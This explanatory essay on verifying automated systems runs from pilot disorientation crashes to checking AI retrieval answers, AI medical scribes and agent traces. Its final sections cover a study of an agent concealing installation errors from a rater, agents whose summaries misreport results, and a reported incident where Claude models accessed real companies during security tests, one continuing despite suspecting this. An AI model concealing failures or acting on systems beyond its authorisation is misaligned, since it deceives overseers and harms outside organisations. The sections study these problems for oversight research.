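The crew of Atlas Air Flight 3591 had working attitude displays, but the first officer apparently followed his senses. The Boeing 767 freighter was approaching Houston on 23 February 2019 when it dived from about 6,000 feet into Trinity Bay, Texas, killing both pilots and a third riding in the cockpit. NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020) lists the accidental activation of the go-around mode among the safety issues. This mode, used to abandon a landing, increases thrust, so the aircraft accelerated.

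According to AINonline (2020), the investigators believe that the first officer, who was flying, mistook the acceleration for the nose rising, thought the aircraft was stalling and pushed forward. The stall warning was silent, the attitude display did not show a high nose and the airspeed was not low. The captain was busy with other tasks, including setting up the approach. AVweb's *Captain, First Officer Divided Control In Fatal Atlas Air 767 Crash* reports that the nose reached 50 degrees below the horizon. It had come up to 16 degrees below by the last recorded reading, when the aircraft was flying at more than 400 knots and pulling over 4 g.

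No recorder can show what a pilot felt, so the board inferred the illusion from the acceleration and the way the first officer moved the controls. Weak flying skills could explain some of the same facts. He had needed extra training on the 767, and *Fundamental Weaknesses* (Werfelman, 2020) reports that he had concealed earlier training problems, and that the board thought this concealment contributed to the crash. Both explanations could be true, since a pilot who reads instruments less fluently is more likely to act on a strong sensation. But even if the illusion played a smaller part than the board believes, an instrument failure can't explain the push.

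Sensation can also change how pilots read a correct display. In a simulator experiment published in 2022, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues gave airline pilots misleading sensations of bank and then asked them to level the wings using the attitude display. The pilots rolled the wrong way much more often than without the false sensations.

### Counting disorientation

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of US regulators and industry, studied 18 accidents and incidents in which airline crews lost track of their aircraft's attitude or energy. In 17 of them, the crew had no good outside view because of darkness, cloud or both. According to the FAA's medical guidance, spatial disorientation causes between 5% and 10% of accidents in private flying, and 90% of these are fatal.

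These figures show that disorientation is deadly, but not how likely it is on a given flight. The 18 events leave out all the flights that pass safely through darkness and cloud. It is also uncertain which crashes to count, because investigators usually infer disorientation from how pilots who died had moved the controls. A crash like that of Flight 294 could count as disorientation or as instrument failure.

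### The horizon, buffet and noise

A real horizon is the best independent source because no sensor or computer in the aircraft can alter it. Bryan and colleagues mention another Illinois experiment in which fairly inexperienced pilots flew reasonably safely with only a very limited outside view.

In February 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost control over the Pacific after one engine lost power, and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. The pilots thought their attitude displays had failed because the angles looked impossible, but the displays were correct. At about 11,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud and the captain saw the horizon, which allowed him to level off. Everyone on board survived.

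The crew of Flight 294 may have been able to see the horizon, but only barely. A month later, an investigator flew the same route at the same height on another moonless night and could make out a faint horizon with the cockpit lights dimmed, but not with them on. The captain was giving an approach briefing when the display failed, and the pilots needed light to read their charts. To use the horizon, they would have had to think of dimming the lights and then wait for their eyes to adapt. The outside view can also mislead, as it did in the whiteout at Erebus.

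Pilots can also feel buffet, the shaking caused by disturbed airflow over the wing, without an instrument. They can tell from it that something is wrong with the airflow, but not what. Buffet shook Air France 447 during its stall and nobody identified it, while the Northwest crew of 1974 mistook the shaking of a stall warning for a sign of excessive speed. Wind noise is similarly limited, since it rises with speed but doesn't indicate direction.

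What pilots feel and hear is most useful for casting doubt on a display. A pilot who sees a violent pitch-up on one display but feels no extra weight has good reason to check another attitude display before moving the controls. The sensation can't replace that second display, because pilots can't reliably judge the aircraft's angle by feel.

### Training and artificial views

Since May 2016, four months after the accident, European rules have required airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from extreme attitudes. The operator of Flight 294 had begun this training, but the two pilots had not completed it. The operator later added simulator sessions in which an instrument gives a false reading and the autopilot disconnects automatically. SHK doubted that training for a false attitude display alone would be effective, because nobody can anticipate every fault.

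Simulators can reproduce only some of the sensations. They tilt the cabin backwards to make pilots feel acceleration, which works because of the same weakness in the otolith organs. They can't keep a pilot floating against the belts for several seconds, as happened on Flight 294. Real aircraft and centrifuges can create stronger forces, but there is little evidence on how much any of these kinds of training reduces accidents. The Illinois result is encouraging, although the pilots took the test soon after the course, when they were expecting the problem.

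Another approach is synthetic vision, which replaces the plain blue and brown of the attitude display with a picture of the terrain ahead. After studying 18 events, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team called for displays like this that imitate the view on a clear day. Synthetic vision could help a pilot like the Atlas Air first officer, because a wide, realistic horizon is harder to overlook than a thin line on a small screen.

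A computer-drawn picture of the terrain would not have helped the captain of Flight 294 if it had used his faulty inertial unit. The computer draws the picture from a stored map and the aircraft's position and attitude, so a false pitch angle would have produced a detailed picture of a climb. An infrared camera fixed to the nose avoids this problem because it shows the real ground and horizon, though cloud can block its view.

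## Checking an AI's answer against the documents it retrieved

A computer-drawn view of the terrain misleads a pilot if the computer draws it from faulty sensor data. People who check an AI system's answers have a similar problem when the system picks the evidence. Many chatbots and office assistants now search for documents before they answer, and show some of the results. The reader can compare the answer with those documents, but not with the ones the search missed.

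### From a question to an answer

A language model that relies only on its training can give outdated or invented answers. Retrieval-augmented generation, the approach tested in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), adds a search:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. The collection may be the web, a company's files or one patient's medical record.
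2. When someone asks a question, a search program scores the passages. Some programs look for shared words and give rare words more weight, while others compare numerical representations of meaning.
3. The system copies the few highest-scoring passages, called the retrieved context, into the model's input along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to some of the passages.

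A reviewer normally sees the answer, perhaps some quoted passages, and the links. The links are not a full record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of which brands AI search engines recommend, cites an audit showing that the pages a chatbot visits can differ from the pages it cites.

### One dose, three faults

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks such an assistant what dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, a patient takes. The assistant retrieves a clinic letter from March that gives the dose as 500 mg twice daily.

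If the assistant answers "500 mg once daily", it has misread the letter. The pharmacist can catch this by reading the passage next to the answer.

Suppose an AI answers "500 mg twice daily" and the clinic letter it retrieved gives the same dose, but the clinic's secretary typed 500 instead of 1,000. A careful pharmacist who checks the answer against the letter will approve the wrong dose, even after reading the whole letter. The original prescription, the box of tablets or the patient could reveal the mistake. An outdated letter causes the same problem, for example if the family doctor has since raised the dose without telling the hospital.

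Finally, suppose the letter was correct in March and the assistant quotes it accurately, but in August a nurse recorded poor kidney results and an instruction to stop all diabetes tablets. The nurse's note doesn't contain the word "metformin", so a search that matches words may rank it too low to retrieve. The only hint on the screen that the letter may be out of date is its date, but the pharmacist could find the note by reading the latest entries in the record.

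| Fault | Answer | Passage shown | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread passage | 500 mg once daily | 500 mg twice daily | The passage itself |
| False or outdated source | 500 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily | Prescription, tablet box, patient |
| Missing document | 500 mg twice daily | 500 mg twice daily | The full record |

When a source is false or a document is missing, the screen looks the same as if the answer were correct, which limits what careful reading can catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 50 because of misreadings, 20 because of false sources and 30 because of missing documents. A reviewer who compares every answer perfectly with its passages still approves 50 wrong answers out of 950, or 5.3%. A reviewer who consults the full record and other sources, but catches only 70% of each kind of error, approves 30 wrong answers out of 930, or 3.2%.

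Retrieving more documents doesn't necessarily help, because some may be false. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), researchers took 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document supporting each answer. They then added one to three documents supporting a plausible false answer. The AI systems did worse as the number of false documents rose.

### How often people open the sources

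In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and most said they verified its answers at least some of the time. Browsing data suggest that people rarely do so by following links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) draws on a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States, who clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with Google's AI summaries. This figure doesn't measure all checking, since users can also click the ordinary search results, and many searches are too trivial to check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT's users checked references most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%.

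In experiments described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot strongly sometimes checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again, which adds almost nothing. Others compared several sources and accepted what the sources agreed on. This works only if the sources don't repeat one another.

Labels that show the AI's confidence can also discourage checking. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check it again. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

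### Experiments with sources, explanations and searches

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers check claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. Later experiments have confirmed this and shown what kind of help works better.

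In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. The third group was told that "a different AI" would check each answer, but the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. Although the researchers had instructed it to justify the answer, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong.

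Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, differences small enough to be chance. But the groups accepted very different shares of the answers: 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. Together, the two sets of figures show roughly how many wrong answers each group accepted. Both acceptance and accuracy count the correct answers that people accepted, so the difference between them comes only from the wrong answers:

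wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

The group that saw the explanation missed (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 59.5%, of the errors. It caught only about 41%, compared with about 74% for the group given the article and 81% for the group given the paragraphs.

Accuracy can hide this problem even more when errors are rare. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the explanation group would be about 95% accurate and the article group about 90%, even though the explanation group would let through more than twice as many errors.

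In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong without help, and asked participants not to search for the answers themselves. Including links in the AI's answer improved accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. Including an explanation improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong.

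Even with links and no explanation, people were right only about 53% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Part of that difference may be because participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so.

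In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, paid raters checked sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Unlike the participants in the other two experiments, the raters could search the web themselves. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the average rater on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

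The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. Search results and quotations helped raters when the checker's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

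| Help available | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jain and colleagues** | | | |
| Own search | 71.3% | 61.5% | About 4 minutes across all groups |
| Own search, AI's search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | About 4 minutes across all groups |
| **Irons and colleagues** (accuracy estimated as above) | | | |
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds |
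| Three retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% | 25 seconds |
| ***Fostering Appropriate Reliance*** | | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 seconds |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 seconds |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 seconds |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 seconds |

The tasks differ too much to compare accuracy between the experiments. Irons and colleagues also timed only the judgements that people got right.

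The benefit of quotations may not last. Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the same pool of raters had gained practice, and the raters' unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made the raters worse.

The experiments provide the most evidence about misreadings. Irons and colleagues created wrong answers that contradicted an accurate article, and the links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* mostly led to accurate pages, so a participant who read the source carefully could find the error. Neither experiment included a false source, or a missing document that participants could have looked for. Both tested only the kind of error in the pharmacist's once-daily answer. Jain and colleagues' raters could find documents that the AI had missed, but the results don't separate the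 three faults.

### Notes written from a conversation

Doctors increasingly check AI-written text as part of their daily work. An ambient scribe is a program, often on a phone, that records a patient's visit, transcribes it and uses a language model to write a clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Unlike the pharmacist, a doctor who was in the room can check the text against their own memory.

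Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played five digital scribes recordings of 14 simulated patient visits and compared the notes with lists of the important facts in each visit. On average, 26.3% of those facts were missing or wrong, with rates from 16.7% for the best scribe to 46.1% for a free one. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The notes averaged three errors per visit that could cause moderate to severe harm. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

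Doctors using an AI scribe in practice report far fewer errors than were found in simulated visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented content in 11.5%. The simulated visits used different scribes and a strict list, so some of the gap is expected. But omissions are also hard to spot, because the doctor must remember the missing fact without a reminder in the note, sometimes after seeing several other patients.

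AI summaries of existing records also leave things out. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4 summaries in which 42% contained invented content and 47% had clinically relevant omissions, although the average potential for harm was low. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries built into their record system. They complained more often about missing information than about invented information, but one summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when it was "moderate".

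*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for each of those six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this to mean that the omitted items were not very important. That is plausible, but the overlap would also occur if people and the AI overlooked the same things.

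### Draft, recording and full record

None of these clinical studies gave the same drafts to two groups of doctors, one with the recording or full record and one without, so the available evidence is indirect. Anderson and colleagues add that nobody has systematically tested how well doctors' proofreading works in practice.

Reviewers with only a draft and their own knowledge can miss many errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address the errors.

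*For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These were mainly transcription errors, though, and a misheard word is often easier to notice than a missing symptom.

Checking an AI's summary against the full record can reveal errors that a reader of the summary alone would have no reason to suspect. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians compared summaries with complete simulated records and reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI's versions. According to one summary, a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was worsening. The record showed that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and that the blood test that would show any worsening had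 not yet been done.

Checking an answer against its source takes time. The simulated visits in Anderson and colleagues' study lasted 13.4 minutes on average, and *For the record* gives a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per note. A doctor who replayed every visit would lose most of the time the scribe saved. Links from each statement to the record should make checking faster, but in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians given summaries with these links did not answer questions about patients significantly faster. Some ignored the summaries after noticing small inaccuracies.

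Comparing several scribes could show a doctor where to look. In Anderson and colleagues' study, all five scribes recorded only 35.8% of the facts correctly, and all five got 4.3% wrong or left them out. For the remaining 60%, at least one scribe was right and at least one was wrong, so a comparison would have revealed a conflict. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* proposes the same idea for transcripts. But if the five scribes had failed independently, they would all have missed the same fact only about 0.1% of the time:

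0.167 × 0.232 × 0.221 × 0.233 × 0.461 ≈ 0.0009

The actual figure was more than 40 times higher, which suggests that some facts are hard for every scribe to catch. All five also worked from the same recording, so none could note anything the doctor saw but never said aloud.

### When the doctor and the scribe hear the same error

A doctor and an AI scribe can both depend on the same interpreter. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. One of the two scribes carried 55% of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 60%. For mistakes in translating the patient's words, the figures were 80% and 100%.

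In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked the patient only about blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have approved the note, since it matched the question and the answer the doctor heard.

The scribes also recorded the Spanish, which a doctor relying on the interpreter could not check. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one scribe still wrote it down. A doctor correcting that note from memory could have deleted a real symptom. The study was small and the visits were scripted, so the percentages may not hold in ordinary clinics.

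Errors in an AI-written note can also be repeated by the next AI that reads it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added synthetic AI content to older hospital records, including tentative diagnoses that the records did not support. Later AI summaries repeated some of these diagnoses. A clinician who reviewed 24 examples judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported, so the test probably overstates the problem. But a doctor who checked such a summary against the record would find the diagnosis there, and so could miss the error.

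### When the reviewer knows better

Reviewers also have knowledge that the system did not retrieve. A pharmacist may remember that the patient has kidney disease, or know that a dose is unusual. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, by Dutch cardiologists, describes some errors that any colleague would spot. Their AI scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun.

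Reviewers can also spot an answer that contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, an AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People rejected wrong answers 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 17% when it was consistent.

Direct experience is even more useful. One of the emergency department drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted them from the draft, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is much better than the 25% to 35% in the study of patient messages, but it is based on a single error.

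Expertise helps less when a wrong answer is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. All of them could see the mammograms and could have rated them without the suggestions. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and a real product may be wrong less often.

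These studies measure how often people reject a wrong draft or suggestion, not how often they notice that a retrieved document is false. People probably notice a false document less often when it is plausible, because they see an answer and a source that agree. One of the staged interpreting mistakes changed "hot" to "sweat", and both scribes recorded sweating. Medical knowledge would not have exposed the error, because a patient could easily have either symptom.

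## Checking an AI agent through its own reports and logs

An AI agent can take actions, whereas an assistant that retrieves a clinic letter only gives the pharmacist an answer. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. The program returns the result of each step to the model, which then chooses the next step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat the model, the program around it and the environment it acts on as one system. They point out that a modest coding agent whose changes can be tested may be easier to verify than a stronger model clicking through someone's account.

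People often give an agent a task and come back when it has finished. They then have to judge work they did not watch, and most of what they know about it comes from the agent.

### Summary, tool output and the state of the world

The reviewer of an agent sits at the end of a chain much like the pilot's:

state of the world → tool output → agent's summary → reviewer's judgement

Tool output is what comes back when the agent runs a command or opens a page. The summary is the model's own text about that output. The trace is the record of the agent's steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use "trace" for everything the system shows about its progress, including the plan, descriptions of each action and the reasons for it, and screenshots. A trace therefore mixes text the model wrote with output it received, and the two can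 look alike on the screen.

Reviewers usually see the summary first. Several people interviewed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only when something in the result seemed odd. Hardly anyone goes on to check directly what happened unless the task makes that easy.

One participant in their first study had an agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries online. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

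| Where the error enters | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Between tool output and summary | One test in twelve fails, and the summary reports that all passed | The raw output |
| Between the world and the tool output | A command reports that it saved a record, but to a practice copy of the database | The real database |
| In something the agent never looked at | The agent compares two shops when a third is cheaper | The reviewer's own search |

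Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can show whether it succeeded, followed the rules and had important side effects. The agent's summary provides no such evidence. Checking the raw output, like checking the passages an assistant retrieves, can show only whether the AI misread its source.

### Tests that wrong code can pass

Programmers seem well placed to check an agent because they can run its code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with an obvious fault in two others, and code with a silent defect in the remaining two. A set of supplied checks caught the obvious faults but missed the silent defects, which broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks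 covered only basic functions.

The researchers used each kind of task equally often. The checks failed only the obvious faults, so once the agent's first version had passed, the chance that it was defective was still

1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 50%

Participants did not know these odds, but many behaved as if a pass meant the code was correct. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

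In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, including refunds and cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A member who paid 50 dollars and got 50 back should have a balance of

50 − 50 = 0

but the defective code gave 50. A test with cancelled charges and no refund would come out right in both versions, so a participant could run it and learn nothing about the defect.

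The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checking aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect in about half the attempts, although their conclusion states that participants never did. In the other half, people mostly reran the supplied example, asked the agent in general terms to check its work, or tested for a different problem. In five cases, a participant had the revealing output on the screen and misread it.

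Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An obvious failure may have made people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

The tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it would be a mistake to apply it to professional software work.

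### Three studies of an agent that uses the web

Many tasks that people give AI agents don't produce code that can be tested. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. The system's trace lists every step the agent takes, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent and could step in at any time. Together they got the wrong result for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which changed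 the price, and only two participants noticed. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and an assumption made in one step was easy to miss.

The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a paragraph with links to screenshots
- a "specification", which listed the task's requirements, marked those the agent had met, and set out the assumptions it had made

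When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each format was used with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow one and still misread a page.

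In the third study, the researchers compared the old interface with a new one that combined the specification with the full trace. Each participant judged four finished tasks with each interface, and half the agent's answers were wrong. The counts in the first three rows below were calculated from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
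| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements. Both came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new interface, people caught the same number of errors, but faster, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With only 12 people, even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

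A weakness in the specification may explain the extra confidence. The researchers marked the requirements by hand, but they relied on the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The checklist could therefore repeat the agent's error while appearing to be an independent check, as the second flight director on an A330 could repeat the first one's error. Participants could also open the real websites, which would have exposed the error, but one said there was too much information to check everything, and that they could verify only individual facts, not whether the agent's search had been complete.

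### Who checks the agent

Developers can also have another program, such as a test suite or a second model, check the agent's work. The value of that check depends on the information the program receives. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation and governance frameworks. They counted a checker as clearly independent only if the document showed that it was separate from the part that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

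Four of the 63 documents met that standard. Another 36 mentioned some form of checking but gave too little detail, 20 were unclear, and the rest either had no independent checker or did not need one. Forty clearly described the tools the agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records it kept. Only 6 showed where someone could stop the agent before a consequential step, and only 2 showed how to undo its effects.

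This count covers only what the documents disclose, so it doesn't measure how many agents lack an independent checker. Some of the papers were about other topics and had no reason to describe one. A single researcher did the coding. The small number is more notable because the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail, where the information was more likely to appear.

Shi and DiFranzo propose that documentation should state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker gets, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. They add that a different model may still work from the same incomplete record, and that a human who receives only the agent's summary has the same blind spot as the agent.

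### Training on ratings from a partial view

A reviewer's mistake can affect a model's later behavior if a company uses the reviewer's ratings to train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pieces of a model's work, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Earlier theory had assumed that the raters saw everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of it.

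In their main example, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics chip and then CUDA, software that needs them. The rater sees only a log file. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The rater values the possible outcomes as follows:

| What happened | Real value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both installed | 11 | Two successes |
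| Drivers installed, agent stopped there | 1 | One success |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | One success, one error |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error hidden | −4 − r | One success |

Here r is an extra penalty for hiding the error. The second and fourth outcomes produce the same log. A rater who sees it has to guess, and p is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. The rating is then the average of the two values:

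(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p(5 + r)

If r is 1 and the rater thinks the two explanations equally likely, the rating is 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. A failure that appears in the log gets −4, so hiding it gets a better rating. Hiding continues to get the better rating as long as p, the probability the rater assigns to a cover-up, is below 5 ÷ (5 + r), or about 83% in this example.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. On average:

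- with errors logged, the real value and the rating are both ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5
- with errors hidden, the rating is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5
- with errors hidden, the real value is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0

Training reinforces whatever behaviour is rated best, so it favours hiding the errors even though doing so leaves the user worse off. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

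Making the rater more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the installation would succeed only one time in ten, so the agent ought to stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. Stopping then gets a rating of 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, while attempting the installation with full logging averages −2.5. Training therefore favours the attempt, because it leaves a visible record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They proved that if training on such ratings selects a worse behaviour over the best one, the worse behaviour must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, a rater who follows a simple model of choice, and that what the rater sees depends only on what happened.

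As a remedy, the researchers also tried a training method that accounts for what the rater could not see. It found the best behaviour in three of four small test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The rater was simulated, and they knew exactly what it believed about the things it could not see. Real raters' beliefs are harder to measure, and sometimes their choices contain too little information to work out what they want, even with a perfect model of their beliefs.

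Lang and colleagues cited two 2024 experiments, by Denison and colleagues and Wen and colleagues, as evidence that trained models learn misleading behaviour when evaluators have a partial view or too little time. Concern has since moved to agents in everyday use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose some of the skills the work requires, and that training may then reinforce the results of their weaker oversight. Their position paper does not measure these effects. The programming study is consistent with the second, since most participants who missed a defect were confident in the code and would presumably have rated it well.

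### A security test with a live connection

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a piece of data hidden in a fictional network. Anthropic had started reviewing its past tests after OpenAI reported on 21 July that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment.

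Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises, knew about the misconfiguration. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) describes the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies.

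By Anthropic's account, the staff and the model relied on the same false description. That description also made the usual comparison between instructions and behaviour less useful. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the data, so a reviewer who trusted the description could mistake a search of a real company's systems for a search of the fictional network.

The models, however, had evidence that the staff lacked at the time, because they received output from the real systems, and they responded to it differently. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* reports that an internal research model stopped once it recognised a real system. In the most serious incident, Anthropic found that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued after working out that it was probably in a real environment. In two of the four runs in that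 incident, it had wrongly concluded that the real company was a deliberate part of the exercise. Anthropic wrote that it found no sign of any model pursuing a goal of its own, and that in most cases the models were "holding a false belief" about the environment. The shared description therefore explains how the tests became dangerous, but not why one model carried on despite its doubts.

From April onwards, the transcripts contained evidence against the description. Anthropic began searching them on 23 July, suspended its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not noticed anything.

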